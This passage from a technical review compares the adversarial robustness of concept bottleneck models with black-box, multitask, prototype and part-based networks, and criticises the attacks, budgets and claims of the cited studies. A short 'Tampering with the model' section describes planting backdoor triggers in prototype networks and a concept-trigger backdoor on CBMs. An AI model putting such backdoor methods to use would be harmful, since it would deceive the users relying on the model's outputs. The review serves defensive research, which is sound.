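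Zhang and colleagues describe the results of Rasheed and colleagues as gains under weak to moderate attacks. They argue that these gains only seem to conflict with the fragility that Sinha and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different kinds of robustness. In their own tests, they compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on the same pretrained network. They added noise to the list of random numbers that an image generator network turns into a picture, rather than to the pixels.

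On generated birds, this noise changed the CBM's answer more often than the ordinary network's at every noise level, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, both networks almost always kept their answers. The bird result is very weak evidence against the sequential CBM's advantage. A post-hoc CBM doesn't use concept labels to train the underlying network, so that network could not have learned the more robust features that a sequential encoder might learn.

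*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) includes pixel attacks, but its main comparison has no black-box network. It compares four concept-based models under PGD and C&W attacks designed to make a model mispredict one or more chosen concepts. Two of the models share a single trained encoder and differ only in how they combine its concept probabilities into a class prediction.

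Chen and Zhao tested these two models on images of five digits to be added up, with an L-infinity budget of 0.11. One model fell below 40% accuracy and the other stayed above 80%. They had restricted the images so that any two classes differed in all five digits, which makes it unusually easy to recover from a mistake about one digit. Even so, changing only the final step made a difference of more than 40 points. Rasheed and colleagues' sequential CBM and its twin have heads of the same shape but with different weights, so some of the 10.7-point difference could come from the head rather than from a more robust encoder.

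## Extra labels without a bottleneck, and bottlenecks without extra labels

Rasheed and colleagues attacked only networks with a narrow layer, so their results cannot show what concept labels do in a network without one, or what a readable bottleneck does without concept labels. Researchers in neighbouring fields have tested both cases, mostly for other reasons and with labels quite unlike bird attributes.

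### Side tasks as a defence

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that networks are easy to fool partly because they learn too few tasks. The researchers trained networks on side tasks, such as estimating depth, using a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each task.

Their theory concerns an attacker who tries to spoil all M tasks at once by raising the average of their losses. The gradient of that average is the average of the M task gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. If the gradients of every pair of tasks have the same correlation ρ, the formula for the model's vulnerability reduces to

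$$V_M \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

A network with four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) is half as vulnerable as a network with one. With ρ = 0.5, four tasks reduce vulnerability only to 79% of the single-task level, and with ρ = 1 they do not reduce it.

This has little bearing on whether side tasks protect a class prediction. An attacker who wants a crow misclassified doesn't care whether the depth estimate stays right, and when only one task is attacked, there are no other gradients to cancel its gradient. Like the gradient argument for CBMs, the formula also leaves out the margin.

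The experiments in which the attacker targets only the main task are more relevant. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the main task was segmentation, or assigning each pixel to a category such as road or car. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a 100-step PGD attack cut the score of a network trained on segmentation alone from 48.58 to 10.15. The score of a network that also learned to reconstruct its input image fell from 49.61 to 11.22. The second network scored about one point higher both with and without the attack.

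In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues used indoor photographs from the Taskonomy dataset and 11 tasks. They trained 110 networks, each on a main task and one of the ten others as a side task, and attacked the main task with 50-step PGD at the same budget. Under attack, 90 of the networks did better than a network trained on the main task alone, and the average improvement over all 110 was 10.23%. Without an attack, 70 did better and the average improvement was 4.7%, so the side tasks here seem to have done more than raise clean performance. The effect under attack depended heavily on the side task, from a 59% improvement in one kind of depth estimate when the network also learned segmentation to a 17% decline in another kind when it also learned to predict shading.

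Side tasks also helped after adversarial training on the street photographs, by up to 2.4 points for segmentation. However, the networks differed in their training attacks as well as their labels, because the multitask network trained on images perturbed against both tasks and the single-task network trained on images perturbed against one.

### The same claim under stronger attacks

Two years later, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues re-tested the claim in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), with 935 networks trained on the same 11 indoor tasks. Their standard attack was 25-step PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the earlier one. Since the tasks use different error measures, they compared networks by the relative rise in error:

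$$v = \frac{\text{error under attack} - \text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}}.$$

The earlier result held under L2 attacks, but side tasks did not reliably help under L-infinity attacks or at budgets above 4/255. Results were worse with larger encoders. When ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 replaced the small ResNet-18, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to attacks that targeted one task.

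The detailed results cover five main tasks, each with four possible side tasks. The side task made the main task less vulnerable in 11 of the 20 pairs under PGD and in 9 under Auto-PGD, the stronger attack. Switching to Auto-PGD completely reversed the results for one task, which was to find the edges where one object hides another.

| Side task added to edge finding | Relative rise in error, PGD | Relative rise in error, Auto-PGD |
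|---|---|---|
| None | 22.57 | 81.77 |
| Segmentation | 12.93 | 135.4 |
| Depth along the camera's axis | 19.29 | 171.8 |
| Straight-line distance | 18.44 | 159.7 |
| Surface orientation | 15.16 | 138.8 |

Under Auto-PGD, all four side tasks made this main task more vulnerable, although a researcher who ran only PGD would conclude that all four helped. Ghamizi and colleagues write that every main task still had at least one side task that made it less vulnerable to the stronger attacks, but under Auto-PGD this is true of only the other four main tasks.

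They also tried to make the defence work by changing how much each task counts in the training loss. For a network that estimated depth with segmentation as its side task, the apparent gain was probably gradient masking. The relative rise in error under PGD fell from 5.74 to 1.25, but under Auto-PGD the two versions scored 17.17 and 18.27.

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that whether a side task helps depends more on how vulnerable that task is than on the number of tasks. They prove an upper bound on how much an extra task can raise the model's vulnerability. The bound depends on the gradient of the new task and the largest gradient among the existing ones. An upper bound can't show that the rise happens, but when they added tasks to the attack one at a time, most of the increase came with segmentation, which fits their proposal. This evidence again concerns attacks on several tasks together.

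The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mao and colleagues used a small budget and, when defending a single task, gave the side task a weight of 0.1 or less. Ghamizi and colleagues used larger budgets and equal weights in most of their experiments. A modest gain at 4/255 on a small network may well be real, but the reversal under Auto-PGD is a reason to doubt it, because Mao and colleagues relied mainly on attacks with a fixed step size, although they ran up to 100 steps.

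Both studies estimate the effect of extra labels without a narrow layer. Neither used concept labels, and a per-pixel depth map gives a network much more detail than a list of yes-or-no attributes. The relative measure also divides by clean error, so it makes a network with low clean error look worse. The most we can conclude about concept labels is that an extra training task is not a defence in itself.

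Later work added side tasks to adversarial training. *GAT* (2023) reports a robust accuracy of 56.21% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, higher than eight other adversarial training methods. On a set of medical images, it reports that the AUC under attack rose from 50% (chance level) to 83%. These networks were adversarially trained, so the gains don't show that extra labels help an undefended network.

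### A path around the concepts

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) presents three hybrids of a CBM and a side-task network. They have a concept layer, but a skip connection carries other features past it to the final layer, so none of them is a CBM as defined here. The first adds these features to a transformed copy of the concept scores, and the second concatenates the two. The third predicts the concepts at several depths and passes them to the output along with the last hidden layer.

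The aim was accuracy with little training data. On the bird dataset, every network used the same frozen ResNet-18, and the two versions with a simple skip connection had about as many trainable parameters as the ordinary network (240,440 and 251,576, against 248,520). The hybrids were generally the most accurate. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no made the plain CBM much less accurate but hardly affected the hybrids, which suggests that much of the information they use comes through the skip connection.

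Opsahl and Antun also devised an attack that changes a model's class prediction without changing any of its yes-or-no concept predictions. Each round starts by computing a pixel change, as in PGD. The attack then identifies concepts that are close to flipping because their logits are near zero. Wherever the pixel change would push one of these concepts towards flipping, the attack multiplies the change by a number between −1 and 0, which cancels or partly reverses it. The attack succeeds if the class changes first and stops if a concept flips.

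| Images | Success of the concept-preserving attack | Success of plain PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Drawn shapes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Drawn shapes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

In both columns, an attack succeeds only if it changes the class but not the concepts. On the bird images, the attack took at most 300 steps of 0.000075, so it could change each pixel value by at most 0.0225.

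The attack works because the head uses the exact concept scores. With 112 scores, many small shifts can together change the predicted species even if no score crosses its threshold. The bird concept predictions that the attack left unchanged were also often wrong already, with 15 or more errors in about half of the test photographs.

The attack exposes a weakness in CBMs as explanations, but it can't show whether they are easier to fool than black-box networks. It succeeds by changing the class while preserving the concepts, and a black-box network of the same shape has no labelled concepts to preserve. Opsahl and Antun also ran the attack only on the plain CBM. A hybrid seems an easier target, because the attacker can change the class through the skip connection without changing the concepts, but nobody has measured this on their models.

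Some related evidence comes from patch attacks. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) tested a network that recognises objects from part-like components. Combining its output with that of a standard network raised accuracy from 75.9% to 93.0% but made the system less robust. This is only weak evidence of what a skip connection might do under small perturbations.

### Prototypes instead of concepts

A prototype network classifies an input by its distances to Q learned points, called prototypes, in a feature space. An encoder maps the input to a point in that space, and a final layer computes the class from the Q distances alone. A person can interpret a prototype by looking at the training examples closest to it. The Q distances therefore form a readable bottleneck that requires no concept labels.

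Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, compared prototype networks with ordinary classifiers built on the same pretrained language models (BERT, Electra and the encoder of BART). They also froze every layer of the language model except the last in both kinds of network, so the two are more closely matched than in most comparisons. The networks sorted film reviews into two classes, news articles into four and Wikipedia articles into nine.

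Sourati and colleagues used five published attacks on text, which has no pixel values to shift slightly. The attacks instead made changes such as replacing words with synonyms or misspelling them, and tried to keep the meaning. The attacker could see the network's outputs but not its weights. The researchers ran each attack directly against the network under test, and also built a fixed collection of perturbed texts that had fooled three other language models.

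Sourati and colleagues report that the prototype networks were more robust in both tests. Training an ordinary classifier on perturbed texts improved robustness more, but requires extra data.

The fixed collection favours the prototype networks. Its texts came from attacks on three ordinary classifiers, including one built on BERT, and Sourati and colleagues kept the texts that fooled all three. An ordinary BERT classifier is therefore tested on texts chosen because they fool a nearly identical network. The direct attacks are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

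Sourati and colleagues call the prototype network "a mere architectural variation", but it also has a different training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{cluster}} + \lambda_i L_{\text{interpret}} - \lambda_s L_{\text{separate}}.$$

The clustering term pulls every training example towards its nearest prototype, and the interpretability term pulls every prototype towards its nearest training example. The last term pushes the prototypes apart. The comparison therefore estimates the combined effect of a bottleneck and three extra loss terms. The prototype networks also had more settings to tune, including five values of Q, two ways of measuring distance and three possible weights for each extra term. An ordinary classifier has none of these settings, so the two hyperparameter searches could not have been equal.

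Varying these settings produced a result that is awkward for the filtering argument. If a bottleneck protects a network by discarding detail, fewer prototypes and tighter clusters should make it more robust. Sourati and colleagues found that both made it less robust. Whatever helped their networks, it was apparently not compression. (Attackers can also tamper with the prototypes themselves, which is a separate threat.)

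### Classifying from the parts of an object

Studies of part-based models come closest to covering every combination of extra labels and bottlenecks. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) trained a segmenter to score every pixel for each named part of an object and for the background, and a tiny classifier to predict the object's class from these score maps without seeing the photograph. In one version, the classifier receives each map shrunk to 4 by 4 cells. In another, it receives five numbers per part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre, and its spread in each direction.

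This is in effect a CBM with a map for each concept instead of a single score. It trains jointly, with a segmentation loss instead of the concept loss. Each part belongs to one class of object, so a reptile's head and a bird's head count as different parts. As in Concept MNIST, the bottleneck labels therefore already identify the class.

The black-box comparison was a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters. The part model, which uses a ResNet-50 inside its segmenter, has 26.7 million. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked both with AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Without adversarial training, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero on Part-ImageNet, a collection of 24,095 photographs in 11 broad classes such as reptiles and quadrupeds. Learning parts therefore gave no protection by itself at this budget. After adversarial training with PGD, the results for the version with the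 shrunken maps were as follows:

| Images | ResNet-50, clean / robust accuracy | Part model, clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet (11 classes) | 74.7% / 37.7% | 85.6% / 39.4% |
| Cityscapes (people or vehicles) | 79.5% / 68.4% | 94.8% / 70.2% |
| PASCAL-Part (5 classes) | 47.1% / 37.8% | 49.6% / 38.5% |

The part model gained far more clean accuracy than robust accuracy, but its small lead in robust accuracy on Part-ImageNet is probably not due to tuning. Sitawarin and colleagues trained both networks with the same six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the part model led under AutoAttack in all six, by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

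The gap was much larger when the two networks were matched for clean accuracy using TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. With both networks at about 91% clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet, the part model was 19.8% accurate under attack and the ResNet-50 was 7.7% accurate. With both at 83.4%, the figures were 38.0% and 31.2%. The part model's advantage therefore shrank as the training put more weight on robustness.

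Four models tested on Part-ImageNet help separate the effect of the part labels from that of the bottleneck. Sitawarin and colleagues' part model has both, and an ordinary ResNet-50 has neither. They also trained the part model without the segmentation loss, which keeps the bottleneck but removes the labels, and a "two-headed" model, which learns the labels as a side task without a bottleneck. Results are given as clean / robust accuracy after adversarial training with PGD.

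| | Class labels only | Class and part labels |
|---|---|---|
| No part bottleneck | 74.7% / 37.7% | 85.7% / 39.4% |
| Part bottleneck | 76.9% / 39.6% | 85.6% / 39.4% |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the part labels. That is right for clean accuracy, which rose by 8.7 points when they added the labels to the model with the bottleneck, but the model's robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points. With part labels, the side-task network had the same robust accuracy as the bottleneck model and almost the same clean accuracy, so the bottleneck made little difference.

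The unlabelled part model's 1.9-point lead over ResNet-50 in robust accuracy may not come from the bottleneck, because its segmenter has several layers that the plain ResNet-50 lacks. The two-headed model shares some of these layers, so to isolate the bottleneck's effect, the researchers would also need a version of it trained without part labels, which they do not report. The table shows the two-headed model's results for the best of five loss weights. Across all five, the model's robust accuracy ranged from 38.2% to 39.4%, so differences of a point or less mean little here.

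The part labels look harmful when measured by relative loss, because under attack the part model lost 48.5% of its correct answers without them and 54.0% with them. But the labels may have helped the network classify harder photographs correctly, and an attacker can easily reverse those classifications. Comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy would settle this, but Sitawarin and colleagues tested the unlabelled version only with PGD training. We therefore don't know how much of the 7-to-12-point lead under TRADES comes from the labels.

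### What the bottleneck contributed

Other variants of the part model also suggest that compression did little for robustness. Shrinking each part's map to a single cell gave a robust accuracy of 39.9%, and keeping 128 by 128 cells gave 40.0%, although the classifier then received 16,384 times as many numbers per part. If a narrow bottleneck filtered out perturbations, robust accuracy should have fallen as the bottleneck widened.

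The names of the parts also mattered little for robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the part labels with outlines of the whole object, and the best of these models reached 83.5% clean and 39.2% robust accuracy, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% with parts. Training on only the centre point of each part gave 82.6% and 39.7%. The more detailed labels improved clean accuracy by two to three points but did not make the model more robust.

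Sitawarin and colleagues also built a bypass, similar to the hybrids of Opsahl and Antun, by feeding the photograph to the small classifier along with the part maps. Adversarial training could in principle teach the classifier to ignore the photograph if it was a liability. With the bypass, clean accuracy dropped to between 72.7% and 82.6%, depending on the weight of the segmentation loss, and robust accuracy was between 37.7% and 39.5%. The bypass thus reduced clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. They had expected an attacker to exploit the bypass, and they leave the reason for the decline to future work.

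These results come from much stronger attacks than most of the CBM studies used. All the operations in the part model are differentiable, and its accuracy fell to 1.1% when the budget rose to 32/255. An attack without gradients left 71.0% accuracy, compared with 39.4% under AutoAttack, as one would expect if the gradients were sound. Attacks that tried to fool the segmenter first and the classifier second were no stronger than AutoAttack. Successful perturbations typically left the outline of each part intact but changed its label, for example from a reptile's head to a bird's.

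Here the unlabelled twin and the labelled model were almost equally robust, and the labelled model was far more accurate on clean images. On the birds, Rasheed and colleagues found that the unlabelled twin was about nine points more robust than the CBMs after adversarial training. The labels could explain the difference. People drew the part outlines on each photograph, so these labels describe what is visible in it, unlike the species-wide bird labels. But the two studies also differ in their networks, attacks and budgets, and nobody has tested both kinds of label on the same photographs.

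Part outlines are expensive to draw by hand, which has kept such tests small. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the need for them by using hand-drawn outlines for a tenth of the training photographs and machine-made ones for the rest. The part model then reached 84.9% clean and 39.8% robust accuracy, about the same as with a full set of hand-drawn ones.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) criticises earlier part models for being tested only on small datasets that suit the method. It also objects that two-stage models add many parameters, although the increase was only about 4% in the main models of Sitawarin and colleagues. Another part-based model, ROCK, contains a step without usable gradients, so its reported robustness may be too high. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* supplies part outlines for every ImageNet-1K category, so researchers can repeat the four-way comparison on a standard benchmark.

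## Attacks on the concepts, and how far they reach the class

Most of the attacks so far have targeted the final answer. But people choose a CBM because they can read its concept scores, and an attacker may want to falsify those instead. A doctor who sees a falsely high score for bone spurs might order treatment even though the model's overall grade for the knee is correct.

Papers on "concept-level attacks" describe three different outcomes, which require different kinds of access.

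| Outcome | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts change and the class holds | Pixels | The weights of the encoder and the head |
| The class changes because the concepts did | Pixels | The weights of the encoder |
| The class changes after an edit to the concept scores | The scores themselves | Write access to the running model, and the head's weights to find the smallest edit |

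The attack of Opsahl and Antun did the reverse of the top row, since it changed the class and left the yes-or-no concepts alone.

### Changing the concepts while the class holds

Sinha and colleagues designed three attacks that change the concepts a CBM predicts for an image without changing the class it predicts. Erasure removes one concept the model had marked as present, introduction adds concepts it had marked as absent, and confounding does both. Each attack follows the gradient of a loss with one term for the targeted concepts and another for the class, and stops if the predicted class changes.

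They drew 500 test images from each of three datasets, Concept MNIST, the birds and the knee X-rays, skipping images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted badly. For digits and birds, erasure succeeds if the concept's probability falls below 0.5. The X-ray concepts are continuous, so erasure succeeds if the score changes by more than 2. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that they erased, averaged over three seeds, and the error in classifying bird species without an attack.

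| Training | Digits | Birds | X-rays | Clean error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 19% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 24% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 21% |
| Robust joint | 22% | 32% | 5% | 27% |
| Robust hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% | 28% |

Hybrid training fits only the encoder for the first half of the epochs, then the whole model at a lower learning rate. The robust versions add adversarial training on the concepts.

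The introduction attack had its largest effect on the digits. In the joint model, it added 114% as many concepts as the digit had at the start, compared with 71% in the sequential model. On the birds, the figures were 33% and 30%. For the confounding attack, Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap between the concepts before and after the attack, as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. In the joint model, the overlap was 0.38 on the digits and 0.20 on the birds.

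These attacks undermine a CBM's explanations. If a perturbation can remove "black wings" from the concepts predicted for a photograph of a crow while the model still classifies the bird as a crow, those concepts do not reliably describe the photograph.

The results are much weaker evidence on whether a CBM is easier to fool than a black-box network, partly because the budget is so large. The stated budget for the birds is 0.2, 40 times the largest that Rasheed and colleagues used on bird photographs. Even the 0.1 that the stated steps can reach is about six times the 4/255 at which both of Bai and colleagues' undefended networks fell to zero accuracy. With a budget that large, an attacker could probably change the class predicted by almost any undefended network, with or without concepts.

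The budget the attack used is also unclear. In a supplementary test, erasure on the birds rose from 65% at a budget of 0.2 to 99% at 0.4. The stated steps could not reach either budget, so this test must have used other settings. The printed algorithm for erasure also has a sign, presumably a mistake, that would raise the targeted concept's score.

### Why sequential models resist erasure

Erasure succeeded less often in sequential models than in joint ones on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training ties concepts to the class through accidental correlations, which makes them easier to attack.

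But the requirement that the attack leave the class unchanged could produce the same result. If a head relies heavily on "is a 4" to recognise a 4, erasing the concept will often change the digit, and the attack then counts as a failure. If the head can instead get the digit from information leaked into the other scores, the attacker can erase "is a 4" and keep the class. The joint model would then look more fragile even if its concept score were no easier to move.

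The results on both datasets fit this explanation. The gap between joint and sequential models is 23 points on the digits, where one concept identifies the class, and 10 points on the birds, where the head can use 112 concepts. Running the same attack without the class constraint would show how much of the gap comes from the concept scores.

The sequential model also loses its advantage in one test, the confounding attack on X-rays, where its concept scores moved by 1.06 on average, compared with 0.57 for the joint model.

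### Robust concept learning

The defence, which Sinha and colleagues call robust concept learning, is adversarial training with perturbations that raise the concept loss. The total loss is

$$L = \gamma L_Y + \lambda L_C + \alpha L_{\text{adv}},$$

where L_Y and L_C are the class and concept losses on the original image, and γ, λ and α are weights. The main text defines L_adv as the concept loss on the perturbed image, but the printed algorithm uses the class loss there. The two versions train different things, and only the first rewards the encoder directly for stable concepts.

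With hybrid training, the defence cut erasure from 51% to 18% on the digits, from 59% to 23% on the birds and from 54% to 1% on the X-rays. But it also raised the clean species error on the birds from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without the defence as similar, which hardly fits the birds, though it is true of the digits.

The X-ray result looks too good. Under the confounding attack, the defended model's scores moved by 0.0019 on average, less than half a percent of its ordinary concept error of 0.53. Doubling the budget left the erasure rate at 1%. Adversarial training may have made the encoder that stable, but gradient masking could produce the same results. The paper reports none of the checks for it that Carlini and colleagues recommend, such as a gradient-free attack.

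Sinha and colleagues included no black-box network in their main or supplementary experiments. They show that attackers can change concept scores and that adversarial training makes this harder, but both are also true of the class scores of ordinary networks.

### From a wrong concept to a wrong class

Chen and Zhao asked whether a model can still predict the right class after an attacker changes its concepts. They cite Sinha and colleagues for the finding that altered concepts often lead to wrong predictions, but Sinha and colleagues designed their attacks to keep the prediction the same.

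Their starting point is the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), a CBM whose concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A neural network, the recogniser, gives a probability for each value of each attribute. The head is a probabilistic circuit, a model of how often attributes and classes occur together. The prediction adds up every combination of attribute values a:

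$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid a) \prod_k P(a_k \mid x).$$

To measure how far an attack moves a set of probabilities, they use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes and runs from 0 to 1. Their main theorem bounds the change in the class probabilities by the changes in the attributes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\, d\big(P(Y|x), P(Y|\tilde x)\big)\Big] \le \sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\, d\big(P(A_k|x), P(A_k|\tilde x)\big)\Big],$$

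where x̃ ranges over the perturbed images within the budget. It assumes that the attributes are independent once the image is known.

The class probabilities are a weighted average over combinations of attributes, and an attacker can only move weight from one combination to another. Moving a tenth of the weight changes a class probability by at most 0.1. A linear head has no such limit. If its weight on a concept is 5, a shift of 0.1 in that concept's score moves the class score by 0.5.

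Chen and Zhao's theorem gives an upper limit on how much an attack can change the model's output. It does not establish their conclusion that the robustness of the whole model depends only on the recogniser and that the circuit does not reduce it, because two heads within the limit can behave very differently. For example, a circuit that ignored the attributes would never change its answer under any attack. The limit also does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If the correct class leads by 0.55 to 0.45, moving a tenth of the total probability to the other class is enough to change the prediction.

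RNPC, the robust version of NPC, shows how much the head matters. It keeps the same recogniser and circuit but combines them differently, in a way that works like an error-correcting code. In one dataset, each image shows three digits, and only ten combinations occur, such as 6-3-7 and 9-6-8. Any two of these combinations differ in all three places. If an attacker makes the 6 look like a 1, the recogniser outputs 1-3-7, which is not one of the ten. NPC still uses the circuit to find a class for 1-3-7, whereas RNPC counts it towards the class of 6-3-7 because only one digit differs.

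If the closest combinations from different classes differ in d attributes, RNPC can absorb up to

$$r = \Big\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

wrong ones. With three digits that is one, and with five digits it is two.

Chen and Zhao compared the two circuits with an ordinary CBM and with a Deep Concept Reasoner, which learns logical rules over the concepts. All four models were at least 98.5% accurate on clean images. The attacks on the attributes used 50 steps of PGD, with L-infinity budgets up to 0.11 on the digits. RNPC's robust accuracy was higher than the best of the others by up to 45% when one of three digits was attacked, and by up to 37% when two of five were attacked (both presumably percentage points). Its lead tended to shrink once the attacker targeted more than r digits. On artificial faces with eight attributes, RNPC and NPC were about equally robust.

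### Where the correction fails

Real categories seldom differ in so many attributes. In the original set of German traffic signs, some types differ in only one attribute, so r is zero and RNPC cannot correct any errors. Chen and Zhao merged the signs into four broad classes to get r = 1. Even then, an attack on one attribute also lowered accuracy on the others. Diamond-shaped signs in this set are always white, for example, so a network may use the shape to predict the colour. The advantage of both circuits over the other two models faded as the attack budget grew. Adversarial training on randomly chosen attributes restored it, but Chen and Zhao do not mention giving the CBM and the rule-based model the same training.

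They suggest enlarging r by repeating an attribute in the labels. This would nominally raise d, but if one recogniser output supplies both copies, the attacker flips both with a single change.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, RNPC's bound is much tighter than NPC's. The proof assumes that random noise in the recogniser limits how much its probabilities can change, as measured by a privacy parameter. At 0.5, the value they tested, the tighter bound is 3.5 for three attributes, 11 for five and 54 for eight. The bound is on total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting.

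NPC and the ordinary CBM differ in more than the head. NPC trains a separate small network for each attribute, on the attributes alone, while the CBM trains one network for all its concepts jointly with the class. A perturbation aimed at one attribute can affect other concepts through the CBM's shared layers, but in NPC it has to transfer to networks that the attacker did not target. The difference between NPC and RNPC is cleaner evidence of the head's effect, because those two share every trained part.

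All these tests target the attributes. An attacker who wanted a wrong class would instead backpropagate the class loss through the head and change whichever attributes are easiest to move together. RNPC's accuracy under that attack could be much lower. The study shows that the head can stop some concept errors from reaching the class, but because it includes no black-box network, it doesn't show whether such a model is harder to fool than the same network trained without concept labels.

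### Editing the concept scores directly

Sridhar computes the attack on the concept scores instead of the pixels. His model recognises 15 of the 200 bird species. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, a linear layer with a sigmoid turns them into 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, and a linear head predicts the species. If the correct species y leads the target t by a margin m, the smallest edit that puts t ahead of y by a small constant κ has length

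$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m + \kappa}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2},$$

where w_t and w_y are the head's weights for the two species. This is the L2 ratio of margin to gradient again, measured in concept scores.

For an ordinary CBM, the reported length of the minimal edit was 0.46, so changing a single score by about half its range would be enough to change the class if the head relied on that concept alone. The SPECTRA defence adds a loss that rewards longer minimal edits, and the results depend sharply on this loss's weight.

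| Weight of the stability loss | Accuracy | Reported length of the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the length from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these results come from two different models. The model with a length above 4,200 lost more than ten points of accuracy, while the one that lost about two points had a length of 14.30.

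The largest lengths cannot be distances to the boundary with another species, because two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest boundary were 4,250 away, the head would predict the same species for every possible set of scores and could not reach 61.6% accuracy on 15 species.

Two features of the method could explain the numbers. First, the full version of the algorithm finds an edit that puts the target exactly κ ahead of all 14 other species at once, so those 14 end up tied. An attacker only needs the target to win, which usually takes a smaller edit. Second, κ stays fixed when the head's weights are rescaled, which distorts the length of the edit. With a margin of 1, a weight difference of 2 and κ = 0.01, the formula gives a length of 0.505. Dividing all the head's weights and constants by 10,000 changes no prediction but raises that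 length to 50.5. Training that rewards a longer edit may therefore only learn smaller weights.

### From concept edits to pixels

Sridhar argues that a defence in concept space also protects the pixels. This is correct insofar as an edit of length d to the concept scores needs a pixel perturbation of at least d/L, where L is the most the scores can change per unit of pixel change.

He then claims that a larger concept change always needs a larger pixel change, which does not follow. Suppose a pixel perturbation of length 0.1 can raise "black wings" by 1, while raising "red legs" by 0.5 takes a perturbation of length 0.5. The larger concept change needs only a fifth of the pixel change. L can also differ between models. SPECTRA updates the encoder as well as the head, so the encoder could become steeper and cancel the gain.

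Only an attack on the pixels can settle this. The paper shows two such attacks, a PGD attack on a photograph of one albatross and a noise attack on another. Both changed the ordinary CBM's answer but not SPECTRA's. The paper doesn't report robust accuracy over a test set or compare the models with a black-box network.

An edit to an internal layer is not comparable with an input perturbation, because in any network, someone who can write to that layer can usually overwrite the predicted species too. The lengths of these edits are not comparable between networks either. If the unlabelled twin has a linear layer at the bottleneck, we can multiply all its 112 features by ten and divide the head's weights by ten. This leaves every prediction the same but makes the edit needed for a given change in the output ten times as long.

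Attacking the concept scores directly is realistic in one case, when an attacker gains access to the interface that lets a person correct a CBM's wrong scores. The attacker can then change the predicted class by altering selected scores. An ordinary network has no such interface. This is a disadvantage of a deployed CBM, but the remedy is access control, and the weakness doesn't affect how the encoder responds to a perturbed photograph.

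### Tampering with the model

Other attackers change the model before anyone uses it. Baniecki and Biecek altered ProtoViT, a prototype network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored image patches. They replaced each stored bird patch with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs, as measured by the network's own features, and then retrained the last layer. The altered model explained a bird's eye by its similarity to a headlight. The best version still identified 85.7% of the birds, down from 87.2%, while the smallest version fell from 84.5% to 77.8%.

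They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, by training it to change its answer when a small patch appeared in a corner of the image. On skin lesions and bone X-rays, the patch changed 75% to 91% of answers in versions designed to keep the explanation looking normal.

Baniecki and Biecek expect CBMs to resist both attacks, because an attacker cannot swap a labelled concept for a picture of a car, and a person can compare a named concept with the image. They did not test this, and the erasure results weaken their second reason, since a perturbed image can make a CBM report plausible but false concepts. They also write that there was no work on backdoors in CBMs. Sinha and Zhang describe CAT, a 2024 backdoor attack that substitutes a chosen set of concepts as a trigger to make the model give a chosen answer.

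These attacks show that a readable layer can mislead its readers, though they don't test small changes in the input.

### The same attack on a black-box network

Attackers can also move the internal features of black-box networks. Sinha and Zhang write that the sparsity of the concept space makes CBMs especially susceptible to concept attacks. The unlabelled twin compresses every photograph into the same number of units, so it could be equally susceptible, and testing this requires attacking both networks.

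The simplest control targets the twin's hidden units. For each concept in the CBM, the researcher picks a unit in the twin and sets a threshold so that the unit is "on" for the same share of photographs as the concept. The researcher then uses PGD to try to switch the unit on or off within the same pixel budget. The choice of units is partly arbitrary because, with linear layers on both sides of the bottleneck, one can mix the 112 features with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the head, which changes the units without changing the predictions. A careful test would therefore include many random mixtures of units.

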